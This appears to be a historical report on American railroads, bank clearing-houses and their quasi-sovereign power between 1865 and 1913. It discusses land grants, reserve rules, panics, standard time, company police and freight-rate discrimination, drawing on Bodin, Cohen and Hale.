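# Railroads and bank clearing-houses in the Gilded Age as precedents for private quasi-sovereign power

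## American railroads, banks and government between 1865 and 1913

Between the end of the Civil War in 1865 and the founding of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, in 1913, private companies in the United States made decisions that most countries leave to governments. Railroads set freight rates that could favour one town over another. In New York, an association of banks called the Clearing House decided how its members would settle debts to one another when cash ran short. Americans call the earlier decades of this period the Gilded Age, after a novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner.

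Private power can be called quasi-sovereign when it covers matters that a state normally decides, and the people subject to it never authorised it and cannot easily escape it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and their critics, now cite both the railroads and the banks as precedents for such power. How good these precedents are depends partly on how the railroads and banks gained their powers, and governments played a large part in that.

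### What governments gave the railroads

A railroad company began with a charter, which created it as a legal person and let it raise money by selling shares. The charter was an act of a state legislature or, more often later in the century, a filing under a general incorporation law. Congress chartered a few companies itself, including the Union Pacific in 1862.

A railroad's charter usually included eminent domain, the right to take private land for a public use on payment of compensation. A railroad needs an unbroken strip of ground, and without this right a single landowner could have blocked two hundred miles of line until the company met his price. Legislatures therefore delegated this state power to the companies. A farmer who refused to sell lost the strip anyway and received the sum that a jury or a panel of commissioners thought fair. Courts accepted the arrangement because a railroad,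 like a highway, served the public. That reasoning later made it hard for the companies to claim that their rates were a purely private matter, since they had taken land as public highways.

Financial History (2020) dates the formal era of railroad land grants to an 1850 act, in which Congress gave Illinois, Alabama and Mississippi 3.75 million acres for three companies to build more than 1,200 miles of track between Chicago and Mobile. The land came in alternate sections on both sides of the line. The government kept the sections in between and planned to sell them at set minimum prices. In return for the land, the railroads had to carry mail and government property at reduced rates.

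*Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements* puts federal land grants to railroads at 131.2 million acres, or 127.3 million after corrections for errors and conflicting titles, based on a study by Joseph Eastman, the Federal Coordinator of Transportation. State grants bring the total to about 176 million acres, slightly more than the area of Texas. By its account, this total excludes another 37 million acres that companies forfeited by breaking the grant conditions. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* treats the same 131.2 million acres as including forfeited land, but it also describes them as land the government had "actually patented", meaning that title had passed, so the figure more likely excludes forfeited land.

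Much of this land went to a few companies and lay in a few states. The Northern Pacific's grants came to 39.4 million acres before deducting forfeited land, and the Union Pacific's came to 11.4 million after deducting it. Cain's *Federal land grants used by railroads, by state* lists 14.7 million acres in Montana and 2.6 million in Illinois. In the thinly settled West, then, a railroad was often also the chief seller of farms, and it chose the price, the credit terms and when to sell. Settlers complained that companies delayed fixing their routes and selecting their sections, which kept at least twice the acreage the companies were entitled to out of use. The railroads were slow to make money from the land, though. By the start of 1872, the Central Pacific claimed to have sold only $513,724 worth and had collected $173,157 of it.

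Most railroads received no federal land. Connecting lines got local help instead. According to *Railroads, Federal Land Grants to (Issue)*, towns and counties gave them depot sites, rights of way and tax exemptions. The network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 250,000 in 1913. Many of the towns that had subsidized a railroad got only one, and their farmers and merchants became captive shippers, with only one practical way to send goods out.

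### Why the old duties of a carrier did not reach far

The common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, already barred railroads from abusing their position. As a common carrier, a railroad had to take goods from anyone who offered them and charge no more than a reasonable rate. Nobody seriously disputed this duty, but it was hard to enforce.

A shipper who thought a rate too high generally had to pay it and then sue. He had to prove the rate unreasonable while the railroad held the figures on its costs and other customers' rates. If he won, the refund on a few carloads might not cover his lawyer, and the verdict did not set next season's rate. It was also unclear how far "reasonable" meant "equal". The usual complaint about rate discrimination was that a rate could look tolerable on its own and still ruin a town whose competitors paid half as much.

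State borders made this worse. A carload of wheat from Iowa to New York might cross six states and the tracks of several companies. Iowa's legislature could set the rate for a journey inside Iowa but not the through rate, and in 1886 the Supreme Court held that a state could not regulate even the part of an interstate journey within its borders. Only Congress could regulate through rates, but it had passed no general law on rates and had set up no agency to monitor them. Until the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, hardly anyone could enforce the duty that everyone agreed the railroads had when they carried much of the country's long-distance freight.

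### Banknotes tied to bonds, and reserves piled up in New York

The banking system also came out of legislation. As Sylla (1969) explains, Congress passed the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864 mainly to help the government borrow for the Civil War, and so required every federally chartered bank to put part of its capital into government bonds. The longer-term aim was a uniform national currency.

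A national bank deposited government bonds with the Treasury and could then issue its own banknotes, up to 90 percent of the bonds' market or face value, whichever was lower (Champ 2007, *The National Banking System*). An act of 1900 raised the limit to 100 percent. In 1865, Congress put a 10 percent tax on the notes of state-chartered banks to eliminate these competing notes. State banknotes in circulation fell from $143 million that year to $4 million in 1867.

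The supply of notes now depended on the supply and price of government bonds, not on the needs of trade. During the 1880s the federal government ran surpluses and paid off its debt, which left fewer bonds to back notes. The circulation of national banknotes shrank from over $320 million in the late 1870s to $207 million in 1889, although nobody had decided that the country needed less currency. Banks also could not easily issue extra notes for a busy season and withdraw them afterwards, because under an act of 1882 a bank that retired any of its notes had to wait six months before it could increase them again.

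And there was a busy season, every year. In autumn the buyers of crops needed cash to pay farmers, and country banks had to find it. They found it in New York, because of the way the law arranged bank reserves, the money a bank keeps back to meet withdrawals. There were three tiers:

- Country banks had to hold reserves equal to 15 percent of their deposits, but could keep three-fifths of that as a deposit in a larger city's bank.
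- Banks in designated "reserve cities" such as Boston or Cincinnati had to hold 25 percent, and could keep half of it as a deposit in a "central reserve city".
- Banks in the central reserve city had to hold the full 25 percent in cash. At first New York was the only such city; Chicago and St. Louis joined it in 1887.

City banks commonly paid 2 percent interest on these deposits, while cash in a vault earned nothing, so out-of-town banks sent them money. In 1905 the members of the New York Clearing House held about $1.1 billion in deposits. They owed nearly $600 million of it to out-of-town banks, according to *Money Creation and Bank Clearing* (Orian Peer, 2023). New York's banks lent much of this money to stockbrokers as call loans, which were secured by shares and repayable whenever the lender demanded.

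A country bank with $1,000,000 in deposits, for example, needs reserves of $150,000. It keeps $60,000 in its vault and places $90,000 with a bank in New York. The New York bank keeps a quarter of that, $22,500, in cash and lends the other $67,500 to brokers. Together the two banks now hold $82,500 in cash behind the original $1,000,000 in deposits, and both are within the law.

At harvest, the country bank's customers want $90,000 in notes and coin. The bank could empty its vault, but it prefers to withdraw its deposit from New York. The economist O. M. W. Sprague, whom Champ quotes, observed in 1910 that banks outside New York showed this preference every year, even for very moderate sums. The New York bank had kept only $22,500 in cash against the $90,000 deposit, so the remaining $67,500 comes out of the cash it holds against other deposits.

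A New York bank rebuilt its reserve by calling in its loans to brokers. This worked for one bank on an ordinary day because the broker could borrow from another lender to repay. But if that lender was also a New York bank, the city's banks as a group had no more cash than before. When many country banks withdrew money at once, every New York bank called in loans and nobody wanted to make new ones. Brokers then had to sell shares, which lowered prices and reduced the value of the collateral behind the remaining loans just as the banks came to rely on it. Tallman (2012), in *The Panic of 1907*, describes the normal autumn pattern as self-correcting up to a point, because interest rates in New York rose and attracted some of the cash back from the interior. In a panic, the cash did not come back and withdrawals continued.

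Advocates of reform at the time pointed out that panics tended to come when seasonal demand for currency and loans was already at its peak, according to *Furnishing an Elastic Currency* (2018).

A central bank could have created extra cash for the season or lent to sound banks in an emergency, but the United States had not had one since the federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired in 1836. The Treasury sometimes filled in. In the autumn of 1902, for example, it bought back $70 million of government debt at well above face value to put money into the banks. But it could do this only when it had a surplus and a Secretary inclined to act. Critics accused Leslie Shaw, the Secretary in 1902, of meddling and of favouring particular banks with public deposits.

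### The ordinary work of a clearing-house

The bank clearing-house, which would fill much of this gap, began as a way to reduce the walking that bank porters did. In the early 1850s New York had about sixty banks, and every morning each one sent a man round to the others to exchange cheques. The banks settled up only on Fridays. Some of the more speculative ones borrowed on Thursday to make the Friday payment and returned the loan on Saturday, so they were in effect lending out money they owed to other banks.

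In August 1853 officers of 38 banks met to find a better way to settle cheques, and on October 11 the New York Clearing House made its first exchange, in a basement at 14 Wall Street. The banks exchanged cheques worth $22.6 million and settled them with payments of $1.3 million. The association had no charter from any government, although its member banks did. Its members did not sign a written constitution until August 1854, because some bankers feared that one would concentrate power dangerously in the hands of a few managers.

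A clearing-house nets the debts between banks, so that each bank pays or receives only the difference between what it owes and what it is owed. Suppose that after a day's business among three banks, Bank A owes Bank B $100,000 and Bank C $40,000. Bank B owes A $60,000 and C $90,000. Bank C owes A $70,000 and B $50,000.

| | Owes the others | Others owe it | Clearing balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $140,000 | $130,000 | pays $10,000 |
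| Bank B | $150,000 | $150,000 | nothing |
| Bank C | $120,000 | $130,000 | receives $10,000 |

The cheques total $410,000. If the banks netted only in pairs, they would still have to make three payments totalling $110,000. With a clearing-house, A pays in $10,000, C collects it, and all the debts are settled.

By 1905 the New York association had 52 members. At ten each morning the manager sounded a gong, and clerks moved in step past 52 desks, delivering 2,652 packages of cheques. Banks that owed a balance had to pay it by half past one, in coin or legal tender notes. Orian Peer gives average daily clearings of $302 million that year and average balances of $13 million, so about four cents in cash settled each dollar of cheques.

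Netting carried a risk. If a bank failed to bring its balance, the constitution required the banks with a net claim on it that day to supply the missing cash at once, in proportion to their claims, and to try to recover it from the defaulter later. In the example above, A owes B a net $40,000 and C owes A, so B is the only bank with a net claim on A. If A did not appear, B would have to supply the whole $10,000, even though its own clearing balance was zero. If B was short of cash that day, it might default too.

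Banks did sometimes lose large amounts of cash in a single day. Orian Peer searched the ledger for 1905 for days on which a medium-sized or large member had to pay out around 10 percent of its deposits, or about 40 percent of a reserve held at the legal minimum. After setting aside cases that might reflect a bank's own management of its cash, he was confident of seven and less sure of another six. That is a small number in some 16,000 entries, but the search left out about thirty smaller banks and, by his account, probably missed other cases. Every member therefore had a reason to care whether the others were sound and to want some say over how they behaved. In a panic, the members also accepted loan certificates, a temporary paper of their own, in place of cash.

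### Chronology

Historians count the panics differently. Tallman ranks those of 1873, 1893 and 1907 as the most severe and treats those of 1884 and 1890 as minor, while Richardson and Sablik, in *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*, count eight in New York between 1863 and 1913. The count depends largely on whether trouble confined to one city qualifies as a panic. Yale New Bagehot's *United States* notes, for example, that the effects of the 1884 panic stayed largely within New York. The table follows Tallman's list.

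| Year | Railroads | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Congress charters the Union Pacific and grants it land | |
| 1863–65 | | National Banking Acts; tax on state banknotes |
| 1871–74 | Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin pass laws to control rates | Severe panic (1873) |
| 1877 | *Munn v. Illinois*: Supreme Court upholds state regulation of rates | |
| 1884 | | Minor panic |
| 1886 | *Wabash* case: Supreme Court bars states from regulating interstate rates | |
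| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | |
| 1890 | | Minor panic |
| 1893 | | Severe panic |
| 1897 | Supreme Court denies the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set rates | |
| 1903 | Elkins Act, against rebates | |
| 1906 | Hepburn Act lets the Commission set maximum rates | |
| 1907 | | Severe panic |
| 1908 | | Aldrich–Vreeland Act, on emergency currency |
| 1910 | Mann–Elkins Act extends the Commission's powers | |
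| 1913 | | Federal Reserve Act |

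## What makes private power resemble a sovereign's

Calling a railroad or a group of banks quasi-sovereign requires some account of what sovereigns do. The French jurist Jean Bodin gave an influential early one in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576).

### Bodin's marks of sovereignty

Bodin defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power in a commonwealth, and its chief mark as the power to make law for everyone without the consent of a superior, an equal or an inferior. He thought the other marks followed from this one, including the powers to make war and peace, appoint the highest officials, hear final appeals, coin money and impose taxes. Absolute power still had limits. A sovereign had to obey divine and natural law and keep his contracts, and Bodin thought no prince in the world could tax his people at will.

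Private people held some of these powers in Bodin's time. Several French bishops and counts had struck their own coins until King Francis I cancelled the right, and many lords collected dues from their dependants by long custom. Bodin did not think these powers made them sovereign. In his view, anyone who holds a power from someone else, under that person's laws and subject to appeal, is only an agent, however wide the power. But he also thought a ruler should never grant the rights of sovereignty to a subject, because the subject could use them to become sovereign himself.

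By this standard no American railroad or bank was sovereign, since all were subject to courts and legislatures, which is why this report calls their power "quasi-sovereign". But a private company can hold a power from Bodin's list, or one much like it, while the public authority above it is absent or does nothing.

### Cohen on property as a kind of rule

Lawyers trained in the Roman tradition keep two ideas apart: *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, and *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. On this view a railroad has the first and a government has the second. Morris Cohen, a philosopher at the City College of New York, attacked the distinction in a lecture at Cornell Law School. As Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, set it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

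1. A property right holds between the owner and other people. Nobody has rights against a plough, but the owner of a plough has rights against anyone else who wants to use it.
2. What the law chiefly gives an owner is the right to exclude others. It does not guarantee that he will be able to use the thing himself.
3. Anyone who needs the thing must therefore get the owner's consent, and the owner can ask for something in return. The greater the need, the more the owner can make the other person do.
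4. Property law also settles who will get goods that do not exist yet. Protecting a railroad's property, in one of Cohen's examples, means giving it the right to make certain charges, and so a claim on what its customers will go on to produce.
5. The power to command other people's services, together with the power to take a share of what they produce, is the essence of what political sovereignty has historically been.

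Cohen concluded that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", and so people should have to justify rules of property in the way they justify forms of government. He was not arguing against private property, and he allowed that civilised life may need compulsion in the economy as well as in politics. He had in mind a recent Supreme Court decision that struck down a minimum wage law. In his view, the decision moved part of the state's sovereignty to private employers, who could now pay a wage too low to live on.

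The fourth premise is the weakest. Cohen said that when a court entitles a gas company to a 6 percent return, it gives the company a portion of society's future output. But the company still has to find customers, and nobody is legally required to buy gas as they are to pay taxes. The more people need gas, the more the charge resembles a tax, and Cohen's third premise already makes the owner's power depend on need.

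### Hale on private coercion

Robert Hale, who taught at Columbia University, had made a more detailed version of the argument four years earlier. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and, with some exceptions, to leave the direction of industry alone. Hale replied that a government already helps some people compel others when it enforces property rights.

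He began by pointing out that a government enforcing property rights protects an owner from violence and also forces everyone else to keep off his property, even if they would have used it peacefully. The owner can lift this duty for a particular person or keep it in place. If keeping it in place would hurt that person, he may do what the owner wants in order to have it lifted. He might pay five cents for the right to eat a bag of peanuts, or work all day at a job he dislikes.

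Hale then considered a worker who turns down every employer. Other people own all the food, and without money he cannot expect them to part with it. He could grow his own or make goods to sell, but other people also own the land and equipment he would need. The law of property as a whole therefore leaves him to choose between working for somebody and starving, even though no law orders him to work for any particular employer.

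In Hale's account, workers and customers can also put pressure on owners, by withholding their labour or their cash. What each person earns therefore depends on how much trouble he can cause others by refusing to deal, compared with how much they can cause him. Hale concluded that if the law moved control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union, the amount of constraint would stay the same but different people would exercise it.

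### Whether a price is like a law

Many readers will object by this point that a buyer can refuse a price, whereas nobody can refuse a law. In an essay on the economist Friedrich Hayek published by the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, the author objects in a similar way to counting a spouse's nagging as coercion, arguing that the other spouse stays voluntarily because they are free to leave, and that nagging is nothing like physical violence.

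Hale answered that a smoker can escape the tobacco tax by giving up tobacco, yet everyone regards the tax as compulsory. Whether the government or a private owner imposes the charge, the penalty for not paying is light, since the person just goes without, but it is enough to make people pay whenever they would rather pay than go without. Carver had tried to separate the two cases by arguing that the government did not produce the tobacco. Hale pointed out that an absentee factory owner did not produce it either. He said that who produced it affects whether the charge is fair, but not whether it is compulsory.

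This works as a reply, but if the five cents for peanuts is coerced, so is nearly every other payment, and "coerced" no longer distinguishes a peanut seller from the only railroad in a county. Hale accepted that nearly all incomes result from private coercion, so he insisted that calling something coercive did not condemn it. His present-day readers often drop that qualification. According to bleedingheartlibertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?*, both progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives now use his argument to indict capitalism.

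The difference between a price and a law is one of degree, and by Hale's reasoning it depends on how bad the alternative to complying is. A seller can charge only up to the point where the buyer would rather go elsewhere or go without. If the next stall sells the same peanuts for six cents, the first seller can get six cents at most. A wheat farmer forty miles by wagon from the nearest competing railroad has a much worse alternative, so his own railroad can charge him much more before he gives up on it. Laws vary in the same way, since people can escape many of them by moving to another state, with some difficulty. So the objection is right that a price is usually easier to refuse than a law, but it does not show that every price is.

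### Four tests of quasi-sovereign power

Four tests help to tell whether a company's power over people who never authorised it is quasi-sovereign:

1. The matter is one that governments normally decide, such as those on Bodin's list.
2. The people affected cannot readily leave, because the alternatives are missing or very costly.
3. The company has discretion. If competition or a statute leaves it only one possible course, it is not really deciding anything.
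4. No public body can review the decision and overturn it.

The test of review is a proxy for authorisation, which is hard to observe directly. Hardly anyone outside a company votes for its managers, but people can authorise a decision indirectly through a court, legislature or commission that could have stopped it. Review matters even when a legislature granted the power, because voters who accept a grant do not necessarily accept everything the company later does with it.

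All four are matters of degree, and none is about wealth. Someone with fifty million dollars in government bonds may decide nothing for anyone else. Monopoly is not enough either. The only maker of playing cards could overcharge, but governments do not normally supply cards and people can live without them. A company also does not need a monopoly of its own. The members of the New York Clearing House competed with one another for deposits, but together they decided what would count as payment between banks in a panic.

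Lobbying and bribery are different because they rely on the state's power. A lobbyist asks an official for a decision, and the official can refuse. A bribe buys one decision from one official. But a company that can repeatedly get the decisions it wants is in effect making them.

That last situation is capture, one of three ways a company can acquire quasi-sovereign power. Another is delegation, in which the state hands over the power, as legislatures did when they let railroads take private land. The third is default, in which a company or association does a job the state has left undone. This is mostly how the clearing-houses came to issue emergency money. A legislature can withdraw a power it has delegated, and it can end a default by passing a law. Capture is harder to undo because the company controls the officials who would have to end it.

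### Railroad time

Until 1883 most American towns set their clocks by the sun, and each railroad ran on the time of a city along its line. *The Adoption of Standard Time* (Bartky, 1989) describes 49 railroad times in use just before the change, while *Whose Time is it Anyway?* (Milliken, 2024) gives an estimate of 80 for the early 1880s. William Allen, secretary of the General Time Convention, an association of railroad managers, proposed replacing these times with zones exactly one hour apart. The convention's members approved the plan in October by 33 companies to two, and the new time began on Sunday, November 18. That morning the Louisville & Nashville ordered every train to stand still for eighteen minutes, wherever it was, and then turned back its clocks.

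The railroads' adoption of standard time looks like a private body making law for a continent, and they did act partly to keep governments out. Congress had rejected calls for a national time in 1870 and 1872, according to the Union Pacific Railroad Museum's *Time is of the essence... or the railroad?*. By the early 1880s, scientists who needed to make simultaneous observations in different places were pressing for federal action, and Connecticut had fixed a legal time that its railroads were supposed to follow. Bartky argues that the railroads did not really need standard time themselves, since each company could plan its trains by any single time. Allen advised his colleagues that "we should settle this question among ourselves". According to Bartky, the railroads' success kept the federal government from intervening for more than thirty years.

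So the railroads gained this power by default, over a matter that governments do decide, as Britain did when it made Greenwich time its legal time in 1880. The railroads also had plenty of discretion. Allen put the boundaries where railroads already changed from one time to another, which suited the timetables but left clocks in parts of the central zone as much as 66 minutes ahead of the sun.

But towns could refuse the new time, and some did. The mayor of Bangor, Maine, vetoed it. Savannah tried it and gave it up because it moved sunset on December 1 from 4:55 to 4:20. In 1889 a Georgia court held that people "in a certain line of business" could not substitute their own standard for the one the law recognised. Elsewhere, officials chose to adopt the new time. American Heritage's *Standard Time* recounts that New York's mayor ordered the city's clocks to conform. Washington changed over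 only after Congress passed an act in March 1884. By that April, 78 of the hundred principal cities were using the new time.

The railroads could therefore decide when a train left Savannah, but not when the city's banks closed. Their power over civil time failed the tests of exit and review. It was closer to what Bodin called custom, which spreads by common consent and binds people only as long as the sovereign tolerates it. Congress made standard time law in 1918 and gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, authority over the time zone boundaries.

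The best-known protest came from an Indianapolis newspaper, which wrote that people would now have to marry and die by railroad time. Milliken reads this as a scathing, if somewhat exaggerated, attack, while Bartky reads it as tongue-in-cheek. Bartky's reading better fits the rest of his evidence, which shows that opposition was concentrated near the edges of the time zones, where people noticed the change in daylight. If anger at railroad power had been the main cause, protests should have appeared all over the country.

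### Company police in Pennsylvania

Arrest is one of the most public powers, yet an 1865 act allowed any railroad in Pennsylvania to choose its own policemen. The company named and paid them, and the governor commissioned them. They then had the powers of a Philadelphia policeman in every county where they had recorded their oath and commission. In 1866 the legislature extended the arrangement to mines and ironworks, whose officers became known as the Coal and Iron Police.

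The governor formally kept control. The 1866 act let him refuse any appointment under it and revoke any commission at any time. *Coal & Iron Police* (Woodruff 1926), an opinion by the state's attorney general, advised the governor that he could revoke all of a company's commissions and had a duty to do so if the public welfare required it. The 1865 act had no such provision for railroad police, but *Railroad Police* (Schnader 1930), written by a special deputy attorney general, advised the governor that he could remove them too because they counted as public officers under the state constitution.

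In practice, according to ExplorePAHistory, companies bought commissions from the state and assigned them to anyone they hired. In 1902, the year of a long strike in the anthracite coalfields, the governor granted 4,512 private police commissions. Woodruff acknowledged sixty years of complaints that companies were using these men to harass and oppress striking miners.

A person wrongly arrested by a company policeman might also be unable to hold the company responsible. As Schnader explained, a railroad could owe damages for what its policemen did as employees. But when they made an arrest as part of their public duties, the courts did not treat them as the railroad's employees, even though it had chosen them and paid their wages.

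A striking miner could get away from the company's police only by giving up his job and often his home, which the company might own. The company had wide discretion over whom it hired as police and where it sent them. Governors had the power to revoke the coal companies' police commissions from 1866. The local history *Coal and Iron Police* relates that in 1931 Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked all outstanding private police commissions and refused to issue new ones, which effectively ended the system. His predecessors could have done the same, but the power was of little use to miners while nobody used it. A test of whether private power is subject to review therefore has to consider whether officials used their legal powers, as well as whether they had them. By that test, the company police held delegated quasi-sovereign power for much of their history.

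### The Erie war

In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt, who already controlled the New York Central, tried to buy control of a rival, the Erie Railway. Charles Francis Adams Jr.'s *A Chapter of Erie* (1869) describes how Daniel Drew, Jay Gould and James Fisk, who were running the Erie, created new shares as Vanderbilt bought up the old ones, so that he spent millions without getting a majority. Vanderbilt got a friendly judge to forbid this, and the three men got other judges to issue contrary orders. When they faced arrest, they crossed the Hudson River to New Jersey with the company's cash. The fight then moved to the New York legislature, which legalised the new shares amid widespread reports of bribery.

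The Erie war is relevant here because of what happened to the courts and the legislature, the public bodies that should have reviewed the directors' conduct. If each side can get an order from its own judge, review exists but protects nobody. Most of the war was a business fight with a great deal of corruption, and neither makes a company quasi-sovereign. Governments do not normally decide who runs a railroad, and an investor who disliked the people in charge could sell his shares.

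Adams feared that corporations would soon control the states that had created them. The events of early 1868 only partly support him, because two rich parties were bidding for the same legislature, which suggests that neither controlled it. His case became stronger later that year, when Gould and Fisk brought William Tweed, the boss of New York City's Democratic machine, onto the Erie's board.

### The English East India Company

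The East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, came closest to a real sovereign. *The Rise of the Company-State* points out that its first charter lacked the explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy that its Dutch rival received. But the Crown later granted it Bombay with "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty", and from 1677 it could mint its own money, according to The World's *Company and state part I* (2022). It also had forts, an army and a navy, and it collected taxes and ran courts. ProMarket quotes the politician Edmund Burke, who in 1788 called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant".

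The company held most of the powers on Bodin's list. People under its rule could not easily leave it, and distance gave its officers in India great discretion. The journey between Europe and Asia took about five months each way, so officers who wrote to London waited most of a year for an answer.

Bodin would still have called the East India Company only an agent, since it held its powers from the Crown. But the company came to claim sovereignty in its own right, as Srivastava (2022) traces with new archival evidence in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. This is more or less what Bodin had warned would happen. Historian Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (discussed in an essay in Reviews in History) likewise treats the company as a form of state that claimed final jurisdiction over people and places.

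Even so, the British state could intervene. In the 1690s the company's opponents set up a rival through an act of Parliament, and the two merged in 1709. In 1858 the British government took over its territories.

The company is a poor guide to what American railroads and banks could do, because it governed whole populations and had soldiers to enforce its decisions. A railroad or clearing-house usually had one or two of the powers on Bodin's list, in a country with working courts and elected legislatures. Whether its power was quasi-sovereign therefore depends on the decision and the people it affected. The same railroad could be one of several options for a merchant in Chicago and the only route to market for a farmer in Iowa.

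## How railroads charged some towns more than others

Railroads usually charged less where they had rivals than where they had none. The gap could be so wide that shipping goods part of the way along a route cost more than shipping them the whole way. For example, trains from the Atlantic coast to Montgomery, Alabama, passed through the smaller town of Troy 52 miles before Montgomery, yet merchants paid more to ship goods to Troy. This was place discrimination, because Troy's higher rate did not reflect a higher cost of serving the town.

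People in towns like Troy thought such rates were plainly unjust. Railroad managers replied that they could not pay for the line otherwise, and their argument had some merit.

### Why the longer haul could be cheaper

Much of a railroad's spending goes to fixed costs. It has to pay interest on its bonds and maintain its track and bridges whether its trains are full or empty. Adding a ton to a train that is already running costs only the loading, a little fuel and some wear on the cars.

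*Railway Problems* (Ripley, 1907) reprints a case from 1899 that shows how little it could cost a railroad to carry additional freight. The Northern Pacific was hauling empty cars between Duluth and St. Paul, northward in some seasons and southward in others, and its management asked the traffic manager to find freight for them. A full car cost the company little more to move than an empty one, so it was willing to accept a very low rate.

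The lowest rate worth accepting is therefore the direct cost of carrying the freight. The highest a railroad can charge is the most shippers will pay before they use another route or stop shipping. At a competitive point, a place served by rival railroads or by water, the rate falls towards the direct cost. Where shippers have no other route, the railroad can charge much more.

Suppose a railroad runs from the East through town B to the port of C, with fixed costs of $1,000,000 a year. Ships will carry C's freight for slightly more than $4 a ton, so the railroad charges $4 there. Town B has no river and no other railroad.

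| | Town B | City C |
|---|---|---|
| Tons a year | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Direct cost per ton | $2 | $3 |
| Rate per ton | $5 | $4 |
| Left over per ton for fixed costs | $3 | $1 |
| Total paid towards fixed costs | $600,000 | $400,000 |

The line just covers its costs. B's merchants ask why they pay $5 when C, which is farther away, pays $4. If the railroad gives B the $4 rate, B's freight contributes only $400,000 and the line falls $200,000 short. If it raises C's rate to $5, C's freight goes by ship and B has to cover the whole $1,000,000. This adds $5 a ton to the direct cost of $2, so B's rate rises to $7.

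Carrying C's freight at a low rate therefore saves B $2 a ton. It also keeps B's disadvantage relative to C smaller. If the railroad gave up C's traffic, C's merchants would still get their goods by ship for slightly more than $4 a ton, and B's disadvantage would grow from $1 a ton to almost $3. On these figures, C's advantage comes from its access to the sea, and the railroad only matches what shipping already provides.

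But this argument holds only if C's rate is above the direct cost and the competition at C is real and outside the railroad's control. At a rate of $2.80, the railroad would lose 20 cents on every ton to C, and B would have to make up the loss. Even when both conditions hold, if B's shippers have no alternative, the railroad can charge them $6 instead of $5 and keep $200,000 a year beyond its costs. The example shows that some difference in rates can be justified, but a town would need the railroad's accounts to know whether the difference it faced was justified.

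Even if the $5 rate is fair, it puts B's wholesalers at a disadvantage. A wholesaler buys goods by the carload from the East and sells them in small lots to shopkeepers in the surrounding villages, so his price has to cover the freight to his own town and then the local freight to the village. Suppose the local rate to a village near B is 50 cents a ton from B and $1.20 from C. The total freight is then $5.50 a ton on goods from B's wholesaler and $5.20 on goods from C's. C's wholesaler can sell for less, although he is much farther away and his goods may have passed through B on their way to him. He has this advantage in every village where the local rate from C exceeds the local rate from B by less than $1.

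The railroad also loses when trade moves from B to C, because a ton delivered to C contributes $1 to fixed costs instead of $3. But it then earns a local charge for carrying the goods back inland, which makes up some or all of the difference.

### Rebates and Standard Oil

Railroads also used rebates to favor particular shippers, even within one city. Two oil refiners there, shipping the same distance on the same line, might both pay the published rate, and one would then get part of his money back. Rates to towns were printed in public tariffs, but rebates were usually secret, so a refiner might know only that a competitor could somehow sell for less.

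Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, was the best-known recipient of favourable rates. In 1872 Rockefeller and other refiners agreed with several railroads that the refiners would get rebates on their own oil and a payment on the oil their competitors shipped. Protests in the Pennsylvania oil region ended this scheme before it took effect, but Standard Oil went on receiving favourable rates. Accountants who examined the railroads' books for the government found that it had regularly received them in all parts of the country. When Ripley wrote, it was under indictment for more than 1,500 offences on a single line into the southern states.

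Railroads could favour a shipper without keeping the rate secret. Ripley describes the "midnight tariff", a low rate that a railroad filed publicly but kept in force for only one day, after telling a chosen shipper to have his freight ready.

Rebates were harder to defend than place discrimination, because two refiners shipping from the same place by the same route cost the railroad about the same per carload. In the worked example, by contrast, low rates to C can help B because C's freight would otherwise go by sea. W. D. Dabney, who had chaired a committee on railways in the Virginia legislature, classed discrimination between persons as "never justifiable" in *The Public Regulation of Railways*, but he thought that a higher charge for a shorter haul was sometimes justifiable.

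Parsons wrote in *The Heart of the Railroad Problem* (1906) that people complained chiefly about favouritism towards large shippers and well-connected interests, rather than about the overall level of rates. He thought railroads discriminated partly because they wanted to and partly because they had to. A shipper with hundreds of carloads could threaten to give them all to a rival line, and the railroad, which had fixed costs to pay, often granted a rebate to keep the business. Such rebates showed the shipper's power over the railroad. A town served by only one railroad could make no such threat, so its rates are better evidence of what a railroad could do to people who depended on it.

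### Southern basing points and the Troy case

In the South, railroads based their general method of setting rates on the difference between competitive points and other towns. They gave low rates to certain cities, called basing points or trade centres, which usually were on a river or had several railroads. The rate to a smaller town nearby was the rate to the basing point plus the local rate from there to the town.

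In 1889, a Cincinnati carriage maker complained about railroad rates to Georgia. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the complaint, he paid the same rate to send carriages 474 miles to Atlanta as 645 miles to Augusta. He paid 30 cents more per 100 pounds to send them to Social Circle, a small town between the two cities.

Unlike Montgomery, Troy was not a basing point. Troy's Board of Trade complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1892, and the Commission's 1893 decision, which Ripley reprints, lists the rates. Railroads sorted most manufactured goods and groceries into classes and set a rate per 100 pounds for each. Shipping goods by sea and rail from Baltimore cost 12 to 23 cents more per 100 pounds to Troy than to Montgomery, depending on the class. Phosphate rock for fertiliser, from the South Carolina and Florida fields, cost $3.22 a ton to ship to Troy and $3.00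 to Montgomery.

Goods from Louisville, St. Louis and Cincinnati came the other way, through Montgomery, so Troy was the longer haul. But the part of the rate that covered Montgomery to Troy was four to seven times as high per mile as the part that covered Louisville to Montgomery. On sixth-class goods, which included sugar, coffee, flour and nails, Troy's rate was 21 cents higher than Montgomery's, exactly the local rate from Montgomery to Troy.

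Troy's wholesalers lost business as a result. Brundidge, a village on the same railroad, was 17 miles from Troy and 69 from Montgomery. Bringing third-class goods from Louisville to Troy and then sending them on to Brundidge cost a wholesaler $1.35 per 100 pounds in freight. Doing the same from Montgomery cost $1.17, even though those goods passed through Troy on the way to Brundidge.

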